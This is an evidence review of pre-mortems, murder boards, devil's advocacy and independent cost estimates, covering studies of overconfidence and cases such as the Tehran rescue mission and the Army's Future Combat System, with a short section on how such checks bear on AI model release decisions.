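# Pre-mortems, murder boards and independent estimates: what the evidence says, and how they could be used in AI release decisions

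## The three practices and the errors they are meant to correct

People who plan large projects tend to expect lower costs, fewer problems and better results than they get. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten went over budget. Organisations can check such expectations in several ways before committing to a plan. In a pre-mortem, the people about to adopt a plan assume that it has failed and write down why. A murder board is a panel that questions a proposal, or its presenter, as hard as it can before the real decision or hearing. An independent cost estimate is a full estimate by people who do not answer to those running the programme. All three take place early, while plans are still easy to change, but they involve different people and give the decision maker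 different information.

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a team building software for military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would not fit easily on some of the laptops used in the field. It would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to the shortcut and, by Klein's account, the project was a great success. This is an anecdote from a psychologist who helped devise the method, and the laptop problem might have come up later anyway. Still, it illustrates the purpose of a pre-mortem, which is to give people an excuse to raise problems and solutions they already know about.

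Murder boards have two uses that are easily confused, one of which is rehearsal. Hans Mark, a physicist who directed NASA's Ames Research Center in California from 1969 to 1977, set up a standing board to question anyone who proposed a new project or research area. According to NASA's *Atmosphere of Freedom* (2014), a history of the centre, the board was meant to toughen presenters before they faced headquarters. Ames was shrinking and rumoured to be closing, and Mark wanted programmes that the staff could defend against any attack. A board of this kind serves the proposers, and it may prepare them so well that headquarters has trouble seeing that a project is weak.

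The same kind of panel can also help the person who has to decide. In April 1980, US forces tried to rescue the American hostages in Tehran, but abandoned the mission at a desert staging point in Iran because they had too few working helicopters. The Special Operations Review Group, the panel under Admiral James Holloway that examined the failure, found that the planners had in effect reviewed their own work. Early on, there was talk of bringing in a few reviewers with special operations experience, but the idea was dropped for the sake of secrecy. The planners briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, three times with no "murder board" in between. The group thought such a review could have helped, but added that no single change would have guaranteed success.

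One example of an independent estimate comes from the US Army's Future Combat System, a plan to equip brigades with networked vehicles, sensors and drones. The sponsor, meaning the organisation that wants approval, estimated the cost at $163.7 billion. The Cost Analysis Improvement Group, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, estimated $203 billion to $234 billion, or 24 to 43 percent more. In March 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, traced the gap to particular disagreements. The independent analysts expected the software to take more time and effort, allowed for trouble with the radios that the network depended on, and added several years of work before the first brigade would be ready. They also counted more equipment per brigade, so part of the gap came from how much the Army would have to buy rather than how hard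 it would be to build.

A pre-mortem among the Army's engineers might well have brought up the software, but it would hardly have estimated its cost. An outside estimator working from a programme's documents would probably never have heard of the shortcut that Klein's developers were keeping to themselves. Members of a murder board can expose a bad argument without inside knowledge of the project or a better figure of their own, but they are limited by the case the presenter chooses to make.

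### Optimism, misrepresentation and overconfidence

Setting aside overruns caused by bad luck, Flyvbjerg and colleagues divide forecasting errors into delusion and deception. Delusion, more often called optimism bias, is a sincere tendency to expect lower costs, fewer problems or better results than occur. They describe experiments in which the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students for a realistic prediction of when they would finish their honours theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70 percent finished late. They had nothing obvious to gain from a low figure, which suggests the error was sincere.

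Deception, or strategic misrepresentation, means knowingly presenting a favourable estimate to win approval. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, publicised a budget of 7 million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House and hurried construction so that it would start before an election. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, later said that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget and "the rest was politics", which would put the true overrun closer to 100 percent than to the well-known 1,400 percent. Utzon was not neutral, since his father had taken the blame. A planner whom Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed about British transport projects described the same practice: "You know that the budget is too low", but nobody wants to hear it, and high costs reduce the chances of national funding.

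Researchers dispute how much of the general pattern comes from lying. *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval* (Osland and Strand, 2010) critiques the theory of strategic misrepresentation, and *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) remarks that decisive proof of dishonesty has been difficult to find. The two explanations are often hard to separate in practice, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves concede, because an overrun looks the same in the accounts either way.

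Overconfidence is a different mistake. It means being more certain than one's record of being right supports, and it need not lean in any direction. Suppose a forecaster gives cost ranges with "90 percent" certainty, but only half of them contain the true cost. If the misses fall equally above and below, the forecaster is badly overconfident but not optimistic. The two often occur together. In one study, a third of entrepreneurs considered their success certain, although more than 80 percent of such ventures fail. People can also be more certain than their own observations justify. After the Iran mission, Odom accepted some of the blame for having encouraged confidence in the operation on "too little first-hand observation" of the rehearsals and staff. He did so in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a memorandum to President Carter's national security adviser.

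These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A pre-mortem helps people who have overlooked a problem, or who have noticed it and feel awkward about raising it. It cannot correct a number that its author knows to be false, because the author already knows reasons why the project might fail and gains by keeping them quiet. A colleague with less at stake might speak up, so the exercise can still help, depending on who takes part. For deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend changing incentives, for instance by making the local authority that proposes a road pay part of any overrun.

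An independent estimate is attractive because nobody has to know whether the sponsor is sincere. But the estimator must be truly independent. One manager told Flyvbjerg and Cowi that consultants will reject obviously bad projects but have an incentive to keep doubtful ones going. The decision maker must also want the better estimate. By March 2007 neither the Army nor the Defense Acquisition Board, the Pentagon committee that oversees major weapons purchases, had accepted the higher estimate for the Future Combat System. In another report on the programme, GAO criticised the Office of the Secretary of Defense, whose analysts had produced the higher estimate, for letting the Army base its budget requests on its own lower figures.

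None of this directly addresses overconfidence. People can replace a low estimate with a realistic one and be just as sure of it.

### Signed and absolute error

The average signed error, which keeps the plus or minus on each miss, shows whether estimates lean high or low. The average absolute error ignores the sign and measures how far off the estimates are, so the two averages can give opposite impressions of the same estimates.

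Suppose an agency estimates four projects at 100 million each, and they end up costing 85, 95, 125 and 135 million. The average overrun is 10 million, so the agency adds a reserve of that amount to every estimate.

| Project | Actual cost (millions) | Error against an estimate of 100 | Error against an estimate of 110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85 | −15 | −25 |
| B | 95 | −5 | −15 |
| C | 125 | +25 | +15 |
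| D | 135 | +35 | +25 |
| Mean signed error | | +10 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 | 20 |

The estimates are no longer biased overall, but the typical error is exactly as large as before. This helps a finance ministry that pays for all four projects, because its total budget of 440 million now matches the total cost. But anyone choosing between project A and project D is no better off, because the estimates for both are still the same when D costs 50 million more.

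Something similar may have happened with Norwegian road projects. In 2000 Norway began to require outside consultants to review the cost estimates of large public projects, under a scheme called external quality assurance. Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 from after it. On average, the earlier projects cost 13 percent more than estimated and the later ones 11 percent less. They concluded that overruns had fallen but that the authorities' estimates had become no more accurate. The conclusion about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because it rests on comparing the sizes of two averages in which overruns and underruns cancel out. To tell whether the typical estimate got closer to the final cost, they would have needed to compare the absolute errors on individual projects.

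### Three questions for the evidence

A claim that one of these practices works could mean that it lowers confidence, makes estimates more accurate, or improves decisions or outcomes. Klein claims that the pre-mortem tempers the "damn-the-torpedoes" attitude of people who have invested too much in a project, helps teams spot problems early, and can improve a project's chances. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

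Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high. Suppose a team is 90 percent sure its project will succeed, then drops to 60 percent after spending an hour listing ways it could fail. If similar projects succeed nine times in ten, the exercise has made the team's estimate less accurate.

A better estimate doesn't necessarily change what people do. The independent analysts may have been right about the Future Combat System, but the Army kept budgeting with its own number. A plan can also improve without a new estimate. Klein's software team improved its plan, and the story doesn't mention the team revising any estimate. People care most about outcomes, but outcomes are the hardest evidence to interpret, because how a decision turns out doesn't reliably show whether it was sound. That is one reason the Holloway group would not say that a better review would have saved the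 Iran mission.

### Release decisions

A release decision is the decision to make an AI model available to staff, selected customers or the public. Like the approval of a road, it rests on estimates. The company has to judge what the model can do, such as whether it could help a person with little training break into a computer network, and how well the safeguards hold when people try to get round them. From these judgements it estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Often the people making these judgements work for the company that wants to sell the model, so they may be sincerely optimistic, slant their answers or be overconfident.

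The main difference from a road is that an estimate of a model's risk is hard to check after release. Once a road is built, anyone can compare its recorded cost with the estimate. Serious harm from a model is rare, so its absence is weak evidence. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of serious harm in the first year after a release at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Both expect a year without serious harm, with probabilities of 99 percent and 99.9 percent. Even ten independent releases without serious harm would have a probability of about 90 percent if the first analyst is right and 99 percent if the second is, so that record would do little to settle a tenfold disagreement.

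When harm does occur, it is hard to attribute. If a criminal used a model, investigators would have to work out whether that person could have committed the same crime with a search engine or a competitor's product. And if a company holds a model back, nobody finds out what effect releasing it would have had.

This makes it hard to learn. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite weather forecasters as an example of people whose predictions are relatively free of error, because they have no reason to lie and get frequent, unambiguous feedback. A company judging residual risk has a commercial interest in the answer and may wait years for any feedback. Its estimates of capabilities and safeguards are easier to check, since users sometimes find an ability that the testers missed, or a way round a filter, within weeks.

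## Experiments on pre-mortems

### Klein's procedure

Klein's exercise starts after the team has heard the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends the next few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein especially wants the reasons people usually don't mention because it would be impolitic. The project manager then reads one reason aloud, and each person in turn adds a different one until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

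In one pre-mortem at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because people lost interest when the chief executive retired. Few people would say that in an ordinary planning meeting. At another organisation, a senior executive pointed out that the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* describes an earlier version of the exercise, taken from a 2003 book by Klein. It lasts about an hour, and the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other.

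A pre-mortem differs from asking whether anyone has concerns in two ways. Team members have to explain a failure instead of judging whether one could happen, and they write before anybody speaks. Klein showed why the writing might matter at a class in 2022, by giving the audience time to read the agenda and then inviting comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott (2023), who was there, had noticed some oddities in the order of events. Researchers who compare a pre-mortem with open discussion change both things at once, so they can't tell which one caused a difference between the groups.

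### The 30 percent claim

Klein's article cites one study, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence on the method, describes a more modest result, in which people who treated an event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were, so their experiment does not support the word "correctly".

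The number of reasons a team lists doesn't show how useful they are. If one team lists ten reasons for failure and another lists thirteen, the three extra reasons might include the problem that would have made the project fail, or they might only waste the project manager's time.

FM magazine's *The premortem* quotes Mitchell and colleagues' cautious claim that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision making". Later writers were less careful. An online textbook from the City University of New York (CUNY) credits the 30 percent gain to imagining what could go wrong, which is closer to what the comparison group did in the 1989 study. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* gives the figure as a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", a different quantity that nobody had measured.

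### Confidence in the plan

There is better evidence that pre-mortems lower confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student used one of five approaches, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The comparison with the cons-only group is the useful one because those students were also looking for faults. Veinott and colleagues attribute the extra drop to treating the failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

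The students then proposed solutions, and their confidence went back up, most of all in the pre-mortem group. The solutions may have been good, which would justify the renewed confidence. The pre-mortem group had also lost the most confidence, so it had the most to regain. A more worrying possibility is that writing a remedy beside each problem makes people feel they have dealt with it, even if nobody will ever carry out the remedy. To separate these explanations, someone outside the experiment would have to judge whether the revised plans were any better.

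The rebound also affects how far the headline result applies to organisations, because Klein's procedure ends with the project manager strengthening the plan, and by that stage the students' confidence had partly or wholly recovered. The experiment can't show whether the lower or the higher ratings were more accurate, because there was no actual lockdown to compare them with.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, ran a smaller test. They gave 53 students an email, supposedly from their university, that reported a possible security breach and told everyone to change their password within five days or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed from 0 to 100. Some then imagined that it had failed catastrophically and explained why, some imagined that it had succeeded and explained why, and the rest did an unrelated filler task. When they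 rated the plan again, the pre-mortem group's confidence had fallen more than that of the other two groups, by 0.81 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions. Only the pre-mortem group differed from the filler group.

In another experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a pre-mortem either alone or in a group, and found no significant difference in confidence between the two. (The reported F of 0.85 and p-value of 0.772 don't match. An F of 0.085 would fit, but the difference isn't significant either way.) They conclude that working in a group did no harm, but with around 20 people in each condition, the experiment would probably have missed a moderate effect.

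It is also hard to know how many reasons to ask for. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) studied students starting 28 days before a real exam, and compared the effects of thinking of 3 or 12 ways to succeed or fail. They argued that people draw conclusions from how easily reasons come to mind as well as from what the reasons are, so a student who quickly thinks of three ways to fail becomes more cautious, while one who struggles to reach twelve may decide that failure is unlikely. If that is right, Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason could backfire for someone who runs out of ideas early.

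However, students may not become less overconfident when they list reasons why they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate that finding in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and failed. Their failure could mean that there is no effect or that their study was too small to detect it. They asked only for caution until others had tried to replicate the finding.

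### Blame and action

The largest set of experiments is also the most critical of pre-mortems. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) recruited 2,345 people online for a pilot and three studies whose plans they registered before collecting the data. Each participant predicted their own performance or set a goal for it.

| Task | Participants | Paid according to results |
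| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting NBA basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | Yes |
| Achieving a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

People in the pre-mortem condition imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. A second group imagined that they had done well, which the researchers call a "preparade". A third imagined their result without being told whether it was good or bad, and a fourth skipped the exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, and they said how well they expected to do.

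The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence. It also led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less of it on their own skill or effort. It did not affect whether they took action to improve their results.

Both effects were clearest in comparison with people who had imagined success. For confidence, that comparison probably overstates the pre-mortem's effect, because imagining success could raise confidence while imagining failure lowers it. Keysor and colleagues also used a filler task for comparison. Against that task, in their small sample, imagining failure made a significant difference and imagining success did not, so the gap between the two was not due only to imagining success.

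The result about blame comes from comparing explanations of a failure with explanations of a success, or of an outcome that could have been either. The comparison can't include the do-nothing group, because people who skipped the exercise gave no reasons to classify. Gandhi and colleagues interpret the pattern as self-serving bias, which is plausible, since a person has no more control over the playoffs when imagining a good result than when imagining a bad one. But success and failure can also have different causes. For example, an injury to a star player can ruin a well-researched prediction, so someone who blames the injury may be correct.

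Outside causes can also be worth identifying. The team in Klein's example could not stop the chief executive from retiring, but it could have looked for a second sponsor. Participants need to ask what they could do about such a cause, and the result on action suggests that people don't do this without prompting.

That result is the most serious challenge to the claim that pre-mortems improve decisions, although it comes from a setting where the method had little chance to help. People predicting basketball games on a website have no colleagues or boss, and no worries they have kept quiet about out of politeness. Klein's software team benefited because one member said something that the others needed to hear. The online studies test how imagining failure affects one person's thinking, but they don't include a meeting where people could raise concerns. The Academy of Management gave the paper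 an award for practical implications in 2022, but Gandhi's CV (2025) doesn't list it among her publications or working papers.

### Finding risks and carrying out plans

*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) and an earlier article by Gallop with Willy and Bischoff compare what people produce in pre-mortems with what they produce in brainstorming. As Collins describes the study, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques and then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

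A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and a risk had to score above 70 on both to count as a "quality" risk. They rated the recommended changes in a similar way, for creativity and usefulness. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes.

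The scenario came from a real project, and the panel knew which serious problems the original planners had missed. The pre-mortem teams were better at finding those problems. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a pre-mortem helps people identify the right reasons, which is what Klein had said the 1989 study showed.

The results still call for caution, partly because there were few teams. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique, and all of them worked on the same case. Brainstorming is also a fairly weak comparison. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, which found that groups who brainstorm together come up with fewer unique ideas than people brainstorming alone. Some of the pre-mortem's advantage may therefore come from having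 people write separately before they talk, which a team could do without imagining any failure.

Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the pre-mortem with a similar exercise in which people think through the worst-case scenario. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complicated and unfamiliar plan, those doing a pre-mortem gave more reasons. In both experiments the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team might benefit from using both.

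The same university also ran the only one of these experiments to measure how well people carried out a plan. Working in teams, 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises. They used a short pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. *Premortem light*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the plans were also better.

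The drop in fouls is encouraging because it is an improvement in what the teams did, whereas most of the other studies measured only what people thought or wrote. Comparing each team with itself also keeps differences in ability between teams from skewing the result. But 52 cadets make up only a few teams, and a field exercise is short, so the cadets could act on a warning within minutes, before anyone had forgotten it or lost the budget to act on it.

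### Confidence that grows during a decision

Teams usually hold a pre-mortem when they already have a plan they like. Recent work on how people come to like a plan suggests that this may be rather late. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) asked entrepreneurs in South Korea and the United States to accept or reject a hypothetical business, either a laundry additive that removes sweat from synthetic fibres or a new surface for wooden furniture. The entrepreneurs read an introduction and then four pages, on distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had written and pretested each of these pages to favour neither choice.

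Average confidence in whichever option a person was leaning towards rose from 31 to 53, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 100 (complete certainty), although the extra pages should have left people about as sure as before. People tended to read a neutral page as good news if they leaned towards accepting and as bad news if they leaned the other way. The surer they were, the more they misread the next page as supporting their view, which made them surer still.

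Participants were unaware that they were distorting the information. Their ratings of their own bias were almost unrelated to how much they had distorted it, with a correlation of −0.04. Boyle and colleagues conclude that warning people about this bias won't stop it from developing.

Boyle and colleagues left out 31 of the 99 entrepreneurs who completed the task, including 8 who never leaned either way and 12 who were already certain after the introduction. Excluding these two groups was reasonable because neither could show the effect, but the average increase across all 99 would probably have been smaller. Of the remaining 68, 20 made a final choice that conflicted with the preference they had stated just before it, although they had learned nothing new in between, which suggests that the data are noisy.

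If confidence grows this way in real organisations, a pre-mortem at the end of planning deals with the result and leaves the cause alone. Imagining failure may make a team less sure, but it doesn't send anyone back to the market report that they read too favourably three months earlier. Boyle and colleagues list four remedies that other experiments support, and most of them start sooner:

- look at all the information together once it has been gathered, so that no favourite emerges halfway through;
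- decide how much a piece of information is worth before using it to compare options;
- argue against your own emerging preference;
- include people who prefer different options.

The last of these comes from a study in which groups of four business students had to agree on one of two alternatives. The groups showed no significant distortion as long as each alternative had a supporter. Those supporters actually disagreed, unlike an assigned devil's advocate, who argues a case on request.

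### A two-minute alternative

If the aim is only to make people less overconfident, there may be an easier way than a pre-mortem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of whom were taking advanced courses at defence colleges. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials put the chance at 90 percent, the statements were true only 57 percent of the time.

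At the start, Friedman told a random subset of the officials that earlier participants had been systematically overconfident, and that nearly all of those participants would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. This material included a graph of the earlier results and took two minutes to read on average.

Friedman measured accuracy with Brier scores. The score for one answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The officials who read the extra information averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

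Overconfident people can become more accurate without learning anything about the subject, just by giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose 57 percent of a set of statements are true. An official who gives each statement a 90 percent chance of being true gets an average score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354, where lower is better. An official who gives each a 60 percent chance gets 0.57 × 0.16 + 0.43 × 0.36, or about 0.246. Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement in the experiment to this kind of caution.

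The warning improved the officials' scores, but even those who read it did worse, on average, than if they had answered 50 percent every time. The officials took the survey only once, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts, and they presumably put less effort into a survey than into a decision at work. Friedman cites other studies in which longer training also worked, including a one-hour online course for volunteer forecasters and six videos for intelligence analysts. In the usual method, calibration training, people make estimates, see how accurate they were and then take another test.

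This success and the view of Boyle and colleagues that warnings don't help can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A warning may do nothing to stop people from misreading evidence while they decide, but they can still make their final figure less extreme without knowing which piece of evidence misled them.

In a study of 1,514 forecasts that Friedman cites, Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. The two-minute warning would presumably have made their forecasts worse, so an organisation needs a record of its past estimates to know which correction to apply.

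Friedman didn't test a pre-mortem, so the study can't show which method reduces overconfidence more. It did check people's answers against the facts, which the experiments on confidence in plans could not do. But Klein's software team would not have learned about the laptops from calibration training. People have a strong reason to choose a pre-mortem when they want to find a hidden fault, but not when they want more accurate probabilities.

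### Students and expert teams

Much of this evidence comes from students or people recruited online, which is typical of research on reducing bias. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two of them used training, warnings or feedback to try to change how people think, and 23 of those took place in a laboratory. Only two of the 100 experiments dealt with decisions by groups. The most common thinking strategy in the training studies was to have people think of arguments against their initial belief, which is similar to a pre-mortem. Fasolo and colleagues found that such methods can work, and that in one study a training game reduced several biases for up to three months. But the review considered only articles in relatively influential journals, so it excluded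 conference papers such as the H1N1 study.

Experiments with students are good at showing cause and effect because, if researchers assign people at random and change only the instructions, a difference in confidence must come from the instructions or from chance. There is also some reason to expect experts to share students' overconfidence. When Friedman gave one of the surveys to 775 people who were not security officials, they were about as overconfident as the officials.

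The benefit of a pre-mortem is harder to generalize from students to experts, and experiments on students could understate or overstate it. A student reading about a flu lockdown has no inside knowledge to reveal, so an experiment may understate what the method does for a team whose members are keeping problems to themselves. It may also overstate the benefit, because the student's career doesn't depend on the plan. An engineer who has spent two years on a project may list a few harmless risks but withhold a serious one in front of the manager who will write their next appraisal. Gallop's managers and engineers had the relevant experience, but they were also examining a plan that was not their own.

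A single session also can't show what happens once the exercise becomes routine. Some evidence on regular use comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility where contractors began using pre-mortems shortly after Klein's article appeared. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by EFCOG, an association of Energy Department contractors, covers 39 sessions held there over almost eight years. The teams wrote in silence for up to 20 minutes, and some included a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. The sessions lasted about three hours on average, and the teams identified 1,232 risks in total, or about 32 per session.

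EFCOG reports that 74 percent of the 425 risks on the projects' official registers came from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews. It concludes that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but the figures don't establish that, because the pre-mortems came first and were credited with every risk that both methods would have found. The later reviews also found major and minor risks in much the same proportions as the pre-mortems had, so the pre-mortems had missed some serious ones. The report has no comparison group of projects without a pre-mortem, and it doesn't show whether the projects that used one went any better. The record does establish that expert teams can keep using the method for years and still fill a page with risks.

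In government, even this kind of record can be hard to get. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend pre-mortems for national security strategy, held theirs "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". They worried that the results, or even the news of a pre-mortem, might leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy. Without a record, nobody can later check whether the group foresaw what went wrong. They also warned that participants could use the exercise to water down a plan or to delay it in a futile effort to remove all risk.

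A direct test of whether pre-mortems prevent failures would need hundreds of projects. If a pre-mortem cut an organisation's project failure rate from 40 to 30 percent, that would be an impressive result for a few hours' work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 360 projects with a pre-mortem and 360 without. At the rate at which Savannah River held its sessions, 360 pre-mortems would take more than 70 years.

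## Murder boards and experiments on assigned critics

A murder board has outsiders look for faults in a plan, whereas most people doing a pre-mortem will have to carry out the plan they are criticizing. The term comes from the US military, and the Holloway group used it in its 1980 report on the Iran mission. NASA credits Hans Mark, who is sometimes said to have invented the practice, only with the board at Ames. NASA's history describes him as applying management techniques he had seen in the nuclear field, so the idea was probably older.

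Murder boards that test a proposal could reduce optimism, while those that rehearse a presenter have a different aim.

### Rehearsing a witness

*So, You've Been Asked to Testify Before Congress* (2003), a U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command handbook for Army witnesses, describes an optional murder board run as a simulated hearing. The witness gives an opening statement of no more than five minutes, and the board members play the committee and ask questions. They can be experts on the subject, people who know little about it, specialists in Congress, press officers or "anyone who can ask tough questions", and some may come from the witness's own staff. Witnesses should practise answering even the questions they think ridiculous, because they won't be able to choose the questions at the real hearing.

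To prepare, the witness reads two study books. One covers the committee, including its members' concerns and what senior leaders have told it before. The other covers the hearing's subject, and may contain likely questions with answers, critical reports by auditors such as GAO, counterarguments to the witness's main points, and anything that might have leaked. The staff compile this material to keep the witness from being caught unprepared, though much of it would also be useful to someone who wanted to test the Army's case.

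The timing also limits what a board can achieve. Witnesses have to complete their official statement first, and the rest of their preparation, including the murder board, follows from it. The Pentagon and the White House budget office have to clear the statement, and the budget office wants it five days before the committee does. By the time the board meets, its members can improve the witness's answers but are unlikely to change what the Army is asking for. In the handbook, the witness's mission at defence budget hearings is to "sell the DOD (Army) budget for the next fiscal year".

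Some of the handbook's advice could make the weaknesses in a case harder to see. It suggests that witnesses use the murder board to practise working their themes into their answers, and that they fall back on a theme when a question is vague. For investigative hearings, it says short answers are usually best because full explanations might prompt more critical questions, though it also tells witnesses to stick to the truth and admit failures. It recommends avoiding disputable budget figures, since the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the White House budget office may have different numbers. The Army's estimate for the Future Combat System differed from the independent one by at least $39 billion, and a witness who followed this advice would not have brought up the gap.

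Suppose half the proposals reaching a headquarters are weak, and officials there approve 90 percent of the strong ones and 30 percent of the weak ones. A quarter of the approved proposals are then weak. If every presenter rehearses, and approvals rise to 95 percent of strong proposals and 60 percent of weak ones, the weak share rises to 39 percent. Rehearsal could instead lower the weak share if it mainly helped good engineers who were bad at public speaking. Presenters would do better after rehearsing in both cases, so nobody can tell from their performance which effect occurred.

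Political candidates use murder boards to rehearse debates, and presidential nominees use them to prepare for Senate confirmation hearings. These boards aren't meant to decide whether the candidate or nominee deserves the job.

### Testing a proposal

A murder board can test a proposal only if it meets while the proposal can still change and reports its findings to someone other than the presenter. In technical work where mistakes have severe consequences, such as operating satellites, board members look for technical reasons to reject a proposal. The board includes experts on the system under review and on every system that connects to it, and they are supposed to report even a slight suspicion of a problem.

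Mark's board at Ames probably did some testing as well as rehearsing. Researchers had to face it before going to headquarters, and some may have dropped a proposal they could not defend. Mark also used the board to make staff think about how the centre's specialist departments should work with temporary projects. NASA reports that Ames people became much better at choosing areas to work in, but it credits a separate strategy and tactics committee. There, a wider group than senior management regularly discussed what Ames should do, whereas the murder board questioned people who had already decided what they wanted to do.

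NASA now has a more formal kind of panel, the Standing Review Board, in which experts assess a programme or project. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (July 2025) found that NASA could not be reasonably sure that the members were the most qualified experts, were consistently free of conflicting interests, or had enough training. The guidance used inconsistent terminology and did not help board members. The auditors blamed a lack of independent oversight after NASA decentralised the process. They warned that decision makers might get less information and that projects might suffer delays and overruns as a result. They did not measure these effects, but their warning suggests that an organisation can't set up a board of critics once and assume it will stay independent.

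People who recommend such panels usually rely on examples. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) argues that the US Army should put red teams, groups trained to challenge plans and assumptions, in its divisions, brigades and battalions as well as its higher headquarters. The argument draws on Army doctrine, historical cases and interviews with military experts. Such sources can show how criticism might have prevented a particular failure, but historians have less reason to write about a board that delayed a sound plan or raised many objections that came to nothing. To find out whether murder boards improve decisions, researchers would need to compare similar proposals that did and did not face one. The nearest controlled evidence comes from experiments in which small groups had to argue about a plan before choosing it.

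### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Researchers have mainly studied two ways of building disagreement into a decision. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan without having to propose another. In dialectical inquiry, one side presents a plan and its assumptions, the other side develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates both before making a recommendation. Murder boards are closer to devil's advocacy, since their members don't have to offer a better plan.

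Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran one of the best-known comparisons in 1986. Laboratory groups worked on a business strategy problem using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, or discussion until they reached a consensus. Groups that used either of the first two methods produced better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily, which matters if the same people have to carry it out.

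Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tried to explain why argument had helped by comparing each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced alone. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, and consensus groups did not. Schweiger and Sandberg concluded that argument makes better use of what individuals can do. However, the average member is a fairly low standard. If four people's plans score 40, 50, 60 and 70, the average is 55, and the group can reach 70 just by recognising and adopting the best plan. That would still be a useful result of argument, and the consensus groups apparently failed to achieve it.

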